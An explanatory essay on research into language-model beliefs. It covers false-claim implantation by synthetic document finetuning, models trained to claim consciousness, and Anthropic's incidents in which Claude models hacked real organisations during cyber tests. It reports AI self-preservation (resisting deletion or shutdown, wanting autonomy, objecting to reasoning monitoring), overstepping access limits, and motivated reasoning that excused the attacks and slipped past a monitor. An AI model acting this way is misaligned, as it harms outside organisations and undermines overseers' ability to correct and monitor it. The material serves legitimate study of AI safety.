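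Much of this work is meant to improve how models are tested. A model that realises someone is testing it may behave better than it otherwise would, so a tester might learn more by convincing it that there is no test. That will work only if the model acts on the claim as well as repeating it.

### From a false claim to a line of code

Finetuning means giving a finished model some further training. In synthetic document finetuning, the training material consists of generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach models, among other things, that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has four steps:

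1. The researchers prepare a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including evidence for it and some of its consequences.
2. A language model turns this description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) each. It lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, comes up with ideas for each type, and then writes and revises the documents.
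3. The researchers put a short marker at the front of every document and mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They train the model to predict the text piece by piece, much as its developers did when they first trained it.

Finetuned models tend to bring up their new subject uninvited. One model, taught that a certain drug did very well in trials, mentioned the drug to someone who wanted advice on a career in health policy. The marker and the web pages make this rarer. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the same description instead of on varied documents, it answered direct questions about the claim just as well but was much worse at applying the claim to related matters.

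They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta. The claims fall into four classes, according to how strongly they conflict with what the model already knows:

- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- earlier events that could have gone differently, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
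- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- blatant falsehoods, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

The researchers compared the documents with two methods that take less effort. In the first, they stated the claim in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's first message. Another model wrote 20 versions, and they used the most convincing one. In the second, they edited the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that the phrase "optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F.

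To see whether a model used the false claim about cakes, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven. The request didn't give a temperature, so the model had to supply one, and the model that had read the documents used 450°F. They also asked about safety rules in commercial bakeries, which should be stricter if the ovens run hotter, and for an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which should be higher if the heat wears the ovens out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth better, and the researchers left out answers that were unclear.

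For most claims, though not blatant falsehoods, both the documents and the system prompt led the model to use the claim in its work and to reason from it about matters several steps away. Editing the weights mostly failed, because it could change one association but the model did not connect the change with anything else.

It can be hard to tell whether such answers reflect a new belief. One of the 24 claims was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to repair a trading program, the model finetuned on documents about this claim wrote code using price levels of 23.6, 38.2 and 61.8 per cent. But the request already contained a hint that traders cluster at certain percentage levels, and a model with edited weights listed the same percentages. The finetuned model gave a clearer sign of a new belief when it justified its design by citing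 the research of Elena Marconi, a scientist who exists only in the documents.

### What happens when someone disputes the claim

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the models would keep the claims when challenged. In one test they told a model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to answer according to what it actually believed. In others they asked it to find the errors in a text that agreed with the claim, or had Anthropic's model Claude argue against the claim for four turns. The models mostly kept claims they had been taught through documents, but often gave up claims that came from the system prompt. Some models with document-taught claims tried to convince Claude that it was wrong.

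Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers taught six of the claims to Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. In one case it wrote that recipes commonly recommend 350°F for cakes but still settled on 450°F. It switched positions partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

A model can use a claim from its system prompt in a task and still abandon it when challenged, because the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. The model still has everything it learned about baking at 350°F. While writing oven code, it has little reason to check the prompt against that knowledge, and assistants normally work with the information they are given. Asking for its real opinion brings the older knowledge back into use. In Bratman's terms, the model accepts the claim in one context without believing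 it, like the builder with his cautious budget.

Slocum and colleagues also told a model outright to pretend that a claim was true. It behaved roughly as the prompted models did, doing well on simple questions and badly when asked to scrutinise its answers. This makes acceptance the more likely explanation for the prompted models' behaviour. However, a weakly supported belief would look much the same, because a model could believe a claim and still give it up under challenge. A system prompt is only a single source, and a driver who heard from a single passer-by that the bridge was open should think again if she learns that he often lies.

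The researchers trained a probe on Llama's activations for true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. For all but the most blatant falsehoods, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false. It did so whether the claim came from documents or from the system prompt, even though the model would defend one kind of claim and abandon the other.

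In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model and trained a probe to identify the false ones, always testing it on subjects left out of its training. The probe identified most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. This doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claims the probe identified, because the probe may have detected that the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

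### Why blatant falsehoods fail

The model that learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text stating the law and asked what was wrong with it, the model could identify the law as false. A person who did this would be a good example of what Schwitzgebel calls being in between believing and not believing.

A false claim about gravity contradicts much of what a model knows about physics, including the orbits of planets and the length of the year, while one about Dustin Johnson's choice of golf tour contradicts little. A model that looks for contradictions to the gravity claim will therefore find them, and the description in the first step of the method can explain away only some. Slocum and colleagues found that the odds the original model gave to a false answer accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in how deeply claims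 took hold, on most measures. Training on more distinct documents helps to some extent. When they trained a model on 2,000 different documents many times over, instead of 40,000 once, the plausible claims did just as well, but agreement with one blatant falsehood fell from 80 to 50 per cent.

How trustworthy the documents looked had surprisingly little effect. Naming famous institutions in them made no difference. In another experiment, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on its belief in the other false claims. When asked, the model could easily tell that such a document was unreliable, but it apparently did not use this ability while learning.

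The researchers found a way to keep a model from adopting the claims. They trained it on conversations in which its instructions described the claim as false and told it to pretend the claim was true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer endorsed the claim. They suspect that this training changed how the model plays a part without changing how it answers otherwise.

These results are hard to reconcile with Shah and Velleman's view that beliefs by their nature respond to evidence. A model that absorbs a claim from documents labelled as false is not regulating its beliefs well. But the model still acts on the claim, as people can act on false beliefs. It uses the claim in its work, draws consequences from it and defends it in argument, so someone who defines belief by its role in reasoning and action can reasonably say the model believes it.

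Newer models have long surpassed the ones Slocum and colleagues tested. Among those tested, larger models absorbed the false claims at least as well as smaller ones, and GPT-4.1, the most capable, was among those that absorbed them most readily. Training a model beforehand on 40,000 paraphrases of an article about the technique did not keep it from absorbing false claims.

### Can a prompt do the work of documents?

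Each new claim requires its own documents and training run, so in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a labelled slot in its system prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents covering up to 10,000 false claims, with each document following a prompt that had the relevant claim in the slot. They then filled the slot with claims that the training had not covered.

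In one example, the slot said that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user asked how old the company was, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered the founding date, assumed the year was 2023, and answered 28. Sutradhar and Roger count an answer as a success only if the model acts on the claim and never mentions the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the success rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 claims, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

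The original model's low score is partly a result of the definition. In a separate comparison, it went along with the claim in 30 per cent of its answers, but it usually said where the claim came from, so only 8 per cent counted as successes. Naming a source isn't a sign of disbelief, since a traveller who says "according to the timetable, the train leaves at nine" may be quite sure that it does. Still, the stricter measure makes sense here because the researchers wanted the model to treat the claim as something it already knew.

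By that measure, the method came close to ordinary document training on questions about a claim's consequences, but it did worse when users pushed back. It also did poorly on events after the model's training data ended, though Slocum and colleagues had little trouble with these. The model had no other information about those events, so it cited the prompt as its source. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the claims about 90 per cent of the time, but at most 20 per cent of its answers did so without citing the prompt, so it seems mostly to have learned to follow the slot in the prompt.

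Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded Qwen3-8B directly for acting on the claim without mentioning its source. This raised its scores, but they acknowledge that it may only have taught the model not to mention the prompt. To look for signs of private doubt, they translated the model's activations into words partway through its processing. When the original model processed a false claim, words such as "false" and "wrong" tended to appear. In the trained models, these words appeared about as rarely as they did for true statements. So the trained models were probably not treating the claim as false while acting on it, although the absence of signs of doubt is weaker evidence than a willingness to defend the claim.

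### Teaching a model to say it is conscious

Unlike the claims about cakes, the claim that language models are conscious is not known to be true or false. Researchers can still train a model to say that it is conscious and see what else changes, as James Chua and colleagues did in 2026 with GPT-4.1, which normally denies having feelings. They finetuned it on 600 short exchanges in which it said that it was conscious and had emotions, while still describing itself as an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that the exchanges had not mentioned.

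The trained model sometimes said the prospect of being shut down made it sad. It objected to people monitoring its reasoning, wanted more autonomy and memory that lasted across conversations, and said it deserved moral consideration. It showed no clear change in whether it wanted a physical body or how it felt about testers trying to provoke it into misbehaving.

Any finetuning can have odd side effects, so the researchers trained other models for comparison. One learned to say that it was not conscious and another that it was running on a toaster, and neither developed the same preferences. A model that learned to say it was a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from the one that called itself a conscious AI. The content of the claim therefore seems to matter, not just training a model on short statements about itself.

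Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) point out in *When AI Says It Feels* that the effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in the two open models that Chua and colleagues also trained, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Instructing the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious shifted its answers in mostly the same directions, and by more than the training did.

The new preferences may come from views the model already had about how people should treat a conscious AI. In an informal test, a critic of the study asked the original GPT-4.1 to suppose that some future AI was definitely conscious, and to rate how good or bad it would be to treat it in various ways, from −5 to 5. It gave −4 to permanently deleting the AI's weights, −2 to monitoring its reasoning and +4 to giving it more autonomy. The ratings had a 0.77 correlation with the preferences Chua and colleagues found. The test used a single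 prompt and a single answer, so the exact figure means little, but the result suggests that the training added only the premise that the model was conscious.

If so, this fits the standard account of action, in which a new belief combines with existing values and leads to a new preference. Another explanation is that the training led the model to play a character, the conscious machine familiar from fiction, and that the preferences are the character's. This explanation fits well with the strong effect of merely instructing a model to act conscious. Challenging the model as Slocum and colleagues did might help to decide between the two explanations. If the model was only playing a character, it should drop the claim when someone asks what it really believes.

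### Do the new preferences affect what models do?

Most of this evidence concerns what the models say they want, but Chua and colleagues also tested the trained GPT-4.1 on tasks. When a simulated colleague asked it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI systems' reasoning, it sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring and protected the systems' privacy. It did this openly, and only because someone had invited it to make changes. The researchers did not see it sabotage any task, and it kept helping with work that it said conflicted with its preferences. In one of ten test settings, it said it wanted unlimited autonomy so that it could keep assisting users.

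A person can dislike a task and do it anyway, so the model's helpfulness does not show that it lacked the preferences it stated. Its inclination to help may have been stronger. The changes to the proposal are better evidence that the preferences can guide its work, but they show little about what it would do if nobody asked for its opinion.

Ishikawa and colleagues looked for effects on tasks unrelated to how the model itself is treated. They trained five small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 90 questions such as "Do you fear death?", rewarding answers that expressed feelings, intentions and a sense of self. They trained a second set with the rewards reversed, to make the models more machine-like. The models trained to express feelings were better than the second set at resisting users who pressed a wrong opinion on them, but they answered less truthfully on a test about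 common misconceptions. Since training had changed both sets, either kind of training could have caused these differences. The differences may also have little to do with belief, because the training rewarded a way of talking.

Hao and Ho (2026) ran a more precise experiment in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*. When a model says "I", it could mean its weights, the process now running, the family of models it belongs to, its goal or its preferences. They finetuned five open models to describe themselves as one of these, using 1,200 short exchanges for each. The exchanges described what the model was and what would count as its end. Another model checked that none of them contained a preference, an intention or a judgement that anything was good or bad.

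The models then chose what should happen in imaginary situations. In one, a maintainer proposed ending a single thing, for instance by deleting every copy of the weights, without hurting performance. In others, the model had to say whether an identical deployment elsewhere was itself, or decide whether to accept being shut down and replaced. The table shows averages across the five models.

| What the model learned that it is | Change in how often it refused to let that thing end (percentage points) | Said an identical deployment was itself | Accepted an identical replacement | Accepted an unrelated replacement |
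|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| The running process | +52 | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Its model family | +27 | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | +8 | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | +24 | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| No such training | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% |

The pattern is clearest in the models that identified with their weights. They became much less willing to let someone delete every copy of those weights, but most accepted a shutdown if the same weights would keep running elsewhere. Models that identified with the running process rejected both kinds of replacement, which is consistent with believing that any shutdown would end them. The small figure for models that identified with their goal is partly misleading, because when they could carry only some of their features over to a new deployment, they put their goal first 46 percentage points more often than the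 original models did.

None of the training exchanges said that it would be bad for the model to end. A Humean would infer that the models already had some inclination to keep themselves going, perhaps learned from human writing, and that the training changed what they applied it to. The results fit this quite well. In 14 of the 20 comparisons where a model considered the end of something it did not identify with, it came to refuse less often, whereas a new, general urge to resist change should have made it refuse more often. An anti-Humean could reply that believing something would end one's own existence is enough to make one resist it, and this experiment can't rule that out.

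The five descriptions also differ on what would end the model. Stopping one running process would end it under one description but be trivial under another, so the descriptions cannot all be true. Yet each one shifted the models' choices in its own direction.

Some of the choices went beyond self-protection. The original models approved a pointless copy of their own deployment 15 per cent of the time. Models that identified with something that can exist in several places at once, such as weights or a goal, approved it 42 to 53 per cent of the time. When Hao and Ho asked how to set up a more capable successor, the original models chose an independent system that followed its human operator 96 per cent of the time. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose this less than half the time, and chose about as often to train the successor as a continuation of themselves.

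In all of these cases, the models chose between listed options in a made-up situation. They had no tools and no access to their own weights, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. As with Beutel and Weber's imaginary portfolio, real actions might follow beliefs less closely than these answers do, for instance if copying themselves took the models effort or meant disobeying someone.

### Do models believe what they say about themselves?

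Developers generally train their models not to claim feelings, so a model's denial might be a habit of speech that conflicts with what it represents internally. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (January 2026), Kaiser and Enderby tested for such a conflict. They put about 50 questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", to open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They also asked the models the same questions about humans and about language models in general.

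They then used truth classifiers, which are probes that estimate from a model's activations whether it takes "yes" to be the right answer. They trained these on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. A probe might learn only to predict the model's next answer, so the training also included cases in which they had told the model to answer yes, or no, to every question.

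The models nearly always said that humans are conscious and usually denied that they themselves are. On questions about its own consciousness, Qwen3-32B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.16, and the most accurate classifier estimated a 0.09 probability that the model took "yes" to be right. For questions about humans, both figures were 0.98. Results for Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-OSS-20B were similar, and for questions about emotions the figures were never above 0.03. When the researchers ordered Qwen3-32B to say yes to everything, it did, but the classifier's average for questions about the model's own consciousness stayed below 0.35.

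Two other kinds of classifier were less accurate on questions with known answers and were swayed much more by the instruction to say yes, which raised one classifier's output from about 0.15 to 0.77. For some questions, they gave a low probability both to the claim that the model was conscious and to the claim that it wasn't. GPT-OSS-20B also said yes to most questions about senses it does not have, such as smell and touch. The models' written reasoning suggests that they sometimes took "you" to mean the user and that double negatives confused them. Kaiser and Enderby describe their findings as preliminary.

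An earlier result from Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to attend to its own processing, and steered it using internal features that they associated with deception and role-play. When asked whether it was conscious, the model reported experience in 96 per cent of its answers with these features suppressed and 16 per cent with them amplified. One reading is that the model says it is conscious once it stops deceiving people.

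Kaiser and Enderby suggest that the features may instead track how far a model complies with its training. Suppressing them would then change the model's belief about itself rather than reveal one it had been hiding. The prompt to attend to its own processing may also explain the result, since Kaiser and Enderby's own questions included no such prompt. They propose to test this by applying their classifiers to answers that follow one.

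A sincere answer can still be wrong. An ordinary probe also classified the false claims that Slocum and colleagues taught to Llama as true, because the model had learned to represent them as true. If a classifier finds that a model is sincere in denying consciousness, or that a model trained to claim consciousness is sincere, the finding is evidence about what training has led the model to represent. It leaves open whether the model is conscious.

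## Did false beliefs cause AI models to break into real systems during tests?

Sutradhar and Roger put false claims into a model's prompt on purpose, whereas Anthropic did so by mistake while testing its Claude models' hacking skills. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In seven test runs, Claude models entered the systems of real organisations.

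Each test asked the model to find a piece of secret information in the network of a made-up company, and none of the prompts said which systems were off limits. Four models reached real systems in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the information. It came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and took data from it, in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.
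- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically. It looked for others and broke into an unrelated company's system.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for doing so did not work. It went on to enter an outsider's system.

### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributes the first three incidents to Claude's false belief that everything it could reach was part of an exercise in which its task was to break in. (The company found the fourth incident in August.) Anthropic called this belief arguably reasonable, and thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. On this account, Claude relied on a false belief about its setting just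 as the boy in Van Leeuwen's game relied on a true one, and the incidents are ordinary cases of error.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named motivated reasoning and recklessness as likely faults in the models, but left open whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the internet was real. On 9 September the company judged the behaviour misaligned. It now thought that the models had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified what they were doing, and had kept trying to solve their task even when this could do harm. It found no sign that they had pursued any goal beyond the task or tried to hide what they did. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

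Anthropic has given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wide access to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026, so nearly all the evidence about these four incidents comes from Anthropic, which made the models.

### Beliefs that cause and beliefs that excuse

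Suppose a driver hears on the radio that a bridge is open and drives past a warning sign towards it. She may simply believe the radio. She may be late, and believe the radio because she can't face the detour. Or she may have meant to try the bridge whatever she heard, and mention the radio only because her passenger objects. In the first two cases, her belief helps cause her to drive on, since she would turn round without it. In the second, the belief is also an excuse, because it spares her an unwelcome choice. In the third, she uses the radio report only to excuse something she was going to do anyway.

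Claude's statements that it was in a simulation could similarly express a sincere mistake, a belief it held because that let the task go on, or a belief that did no work. Clear proof that the target is real should affect the model differently in each case:

- If the mistake was sincere, the model should stop once the proof changes its mind, and weaker evidence should at least raise its doubts.
- If it held the belief because that let it continue, it should explain away weaker evidence. Proof that leaves no room for this should stop it, or send it looking for another way to continue.
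- If the belief did no work, proof should change what the model says but not what it does.

A sincere model and a motivated one may both stop when shown clear proof, so how a model responds to weaker evidence also matters.

### How Mythos 5 handled the evidence

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine security certificates it saw and because the date on the systems was 2026. When outside security scanners began installing its software, it took them for scripted actors.

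To test whether the model could have told that the systems were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of the run's output without the preceding context. The copies judged that 79 per cent of it came from real systems. In its written reasoning during the run, the model clearly treated the output as real at only 1 per cent of steps, described it as simulated at 72 per cent, and did not address the question at the rest.

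The copies had not read a prompt saying there was no internet, so this comparison is less damning than it looks. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should need more evidence to conclude that the internet is real. If the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each sign of reality is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, it takes ten independent signs to make the odds about even. Signs from a carefully built simulation would not be independent, because its builders would have tried to make everything look real.

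The change in the model's answers is harder to reconcile with a sincere mistake. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 per cent of its answers. By the time it published the software, more than 1,000 steps later, it almost never did, although it had seen far more of the real internet by then. It also admitted possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read (27 per cent of answers, against 13 per cent).

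When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said that its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 per cent. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5 per cent. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered this to 1 or 2 per cent at most, though it had learned nothing new about the target.

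Even 5 per cent may be too much. Suppose that attacking a real organisation is 100 times as bad as completing the exercise is good. The attack is then worthwhile only if the probability that the target is real is below 1/101, or about 1 per cent. A model could sincerely believe that it was probably in a simulation and still be reckless to act on that belief. (Mythos 5 did point out that its next step was not itself the harmful one.)

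Anthropic also changed the evidence at chosen points in the transcript and re-ran the model from there. In replays that began just before the model committed to its plan, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays either way. That result alone suggests that the belief did not affect the model's actions, but when Anthropic inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by its original route. In 22 per cent of those replays, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

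The belief seems to have affected what the model did, since the model acted differently once the belief was completely removed. The replays fit a motivated belief, but they also fit a sincere belief combined with recklessness. A reckless model might continue until it was nearly sure that its target was real, just as the driver in the first section keeps to the bridge until her confidence falls below a threshold. The answers that changed without new evidence therefore support the case for bias more than the replays do.

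Something besides belief also made the model continue. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to access made the model stop in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next step, but in only 40 per cent when the same reminder came three steps earlier.

Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's activations into words. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its surroundings simulated, the translation suggested that they were real. The translations can include made-up details, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

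The statements would have swayed an observer, whatever part they played in the model's own choices. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when it could not.

### The model that stopped

The internal research model spent much longer than Mythos 5 testing whether the internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica of the internet, and mistook the systems it attacked for other competitors' targets. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and ended the attack. Anthropic cited this as a hopeful sign in July. Stopping at that point is also what one would expect if a sincere false belief had been driving the attack.

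However, when Anthropic re-ran the model from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 per cent of replays. If the model had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten steps, it would more likely than not stop within 130 steps. If it continued in the other replays for a lasting reason, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

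The researchers then varied the information the model had. When they replaced the real company name with a fictitious one, the model never backed off. It always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. This is good evidence that a belief about the target can determine whether the model continues the attack, although a model may also just tend to continue consistently from whatever its reasoning already contains. The model seldom reached the correct conclusion and acted on it unaided.

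The model also seems to have leaned towards the convenient conclusion that its targets were simulated. Separate copies of it judged 66 per cent of the evidence it had gathered to be signs of a real internet, while the model had classed 31 per cent that way in its own reasoning. When Anthropic replaced the evidence with unambiguous signs that the internet was real, the model attacked none of the targets but always began looking for simulated ones. When asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it carried on with the task, usually arguing that the target was simulated. This argument sounds like an excuse, though a model that sincerely believed it could have said and done the same.

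Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model lost its original target, using new instructions that let it end the task without penalty if something in its environment had failed. The model gave up within four steps in every replay. In the real run it had no such option, and concluding that other systems were part of the exercise allowed it to continue.

### A false belief about permission

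Opus 4.7's reasoning described a real website with real users, and when asked, the model said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, so it did not make the mistake that Anthropic first emphasised. It also said 75 per cent of the time that it had permission to enter the system, apparently because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the name matched. If a false belief caused this attack, it was the belief that the model had permission.

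The replays support this. Adding a record that the company had existed for years made no difference, and the model still engaged with the company's system in about two-thirds of replays. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those replays the model only read from the system. A message from the user forbidding access reduced it to zero. But a prohibition is an order as well as information, so a model might obey it without having held any earlier view about permission. Opus 4.7 raised the question of permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays. When Anthropic asked who exactly had authorised it, it always conceded that nobody had. It seems to have taken permission for granted, much as people rely on beliefs they never think about.

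### How often the behaviour recurs

Anthropic built new simulations in which the only solution lay outside the systems the model was allowed to use. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent of runs. The software that ran the simulations was designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than they would be elsewhere.

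Mythos 5 described the whole environment as simulated in 76 per cent of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but called the people in them bots or actors. This suggests that the model needed to believe, or at least to say, that something was fake before it would act. In these runs the belief was true, which makes it hard to say how much of the behaviour was misaligned.

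Mythos 5 also attacked real people in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the intended limits in nine of 43 runs. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute did not yet know to what extent the model believed it was in a fictional scenario.

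In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated one of these runs, in which Mythos 5 had targeted the maintainer of a public software project. They recreated the situation with simulated tools and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, inserting up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. With all 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

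These results give more support than Anthropic's to the view that the belief did not affect what the models did. The difference may come from where the information appeared. Anthropic's decisive line was in the latest output the model had seen, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary that also contained the model's earlier statements to the contrary. Asking the model about the maintainer may also have made it consider something it otherwise overlooked. Depending on the model tested, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

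### Why the errors favour a simulation

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of plainly bad argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. All of them supported the conclusion that he was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file for AI coding assistants, but human programmers use such assistants too. Mythos 5 gave more of these bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers conclude that it was probably engaging in a form of motivated reasoning, and that its likely motive was to complete the task.

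One-sided errors can also come from experience, without any motive. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that this may incline its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Like the chicks that kept walking towards a retreating food bowl, such a model would be relying on something that had always been true before.

One of Anthropic's training experiments is some evidence that being used to simulations was not the only reason the models argued badly. The company left certain exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained another version from the same midway point with a wider range of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, that version averaged about 2.8 in simulated tests and Mythos 5 about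 4.1. If the models argued badly only because they were used to simulations, learning to give up should not have improved their arguments much.

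## Why do AI agents fail to act on information they hold?

While Mythos 5 was writing that the systems it attacked were simulated, a tool that translated its activations into words sometimes suggested that the systems were real. If those translations were right, the model held information that did not guide its actions. Researchers have reported similar failures in simpler settings, such as mazes, games and medical messages, where they know what the agent should have done. Most of them use the word "belief" for anything a probe can read from a model's activations, whether or not the model uses it.

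### Measuring the gap

An agent may choose badly because it lacks information or because it doesn't use the information it has. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, separated these failures with a formula. It starts from regret, which is how much less the chosen action is worth than the best one available. Since the agent may be unsure what situation it is in, they work out the regret in each situation it considers possible and take the average, weighted by its confidence in each. This expected regret has two parts:

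expected regret = belief-action gap + value of perfect information.

The belief-action gap is the value the agent loses by not choosing the action that its own beliefs and values favour. The value of perfect information is how much better it could expect to do if it learned the true situation before choosing. Let V(*a*) be the value of an action *a*, which depends on the situation, let *c* be the action the agent chose, and let E stand for the average over the agent's beliefs. Then

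gap = max E[V(*a*)] − E[V(*c*)]

value of information = E[max V(*a*)] − max E[V(*a*)],

where "max" means the highest value that any action offers. Adding the two lines cancels max E[V(*a*)] and leaves E[max V(*a*)] − E[V(*c*)], the expected regret.

Suppose an agent at a junction believes there is a 0.8 probability that its goal is to the left and a 0.2 probability that it is to the right. Going the correct way is worth 1 and going the wrong way is worth 0, so the agent can expect 0.8 from turning left and 0.2 from turning right. If it knew where the goal was, it could always get 1, so perfect information is worth 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

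| Choice | Expected value | Belief-action gap | Value of perfect information | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The calculation doesn't use the goal's actual location. If the goal is on the right, an agent that turns right will reach it by luck, but its gap is still 0.6. An agent that is certain of something false and acts on it has no gap and no expected regret, even though it will fail.

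Okcu and colleagues applied the formula to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as it moved around a nine-by-nine grid. It had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid as text, reasoned in writing, and moved one cell up, down, left or right. The researchers analysed 3,194 of these decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose a move at each step before reasoning.

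They used probes on the model's activations to estimate its beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated its values by looking for the set that best explained its moves.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model chose immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But reasoning made its position harder to decode. In situations they had not been trained on, the probes identified the exact cell 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards, compared with 2.6 per cent for random guesses among the 39 open cells. They came within one step of it 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 per cent afterwards. Because the decoded beliefs were less certain, the value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314, and expected regret fell only from 0.681 to 0.582. The probes read the last few pieces of text before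 the move, and by then the model may have needed to represent its next move more than its position.

Inferring an agent's values from its choices can mismeasure the gap between the two, a problem economists also face. If an agent regularly acts against its values, the method will infer other values that make its behaviour look sensible, and the gap will seem too small. If the inferred values predict its choices poorly, the gap will seem too large. Okcu and colleagues inferred one set of values for the immediate choices and another for the choices after reasoning. In new situations, the first set predicted 29.2 per cent of the immediate choices, barely better than guessing among four moves, and the second predicted 45.2 per cent of the later ones. Some of the fall in the gap may therefore come from a better estimate of the model's values.

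Simpler evidence avoids this problem. In three cases the model tried to walk into a wall, but when the researchers asked it separately whether that direction was blocked, it correctly said yes. No plausible set of values would explain that move. However, the question may have led the model to check something it had not checked when it chose its move.

### Biases towards certain actions

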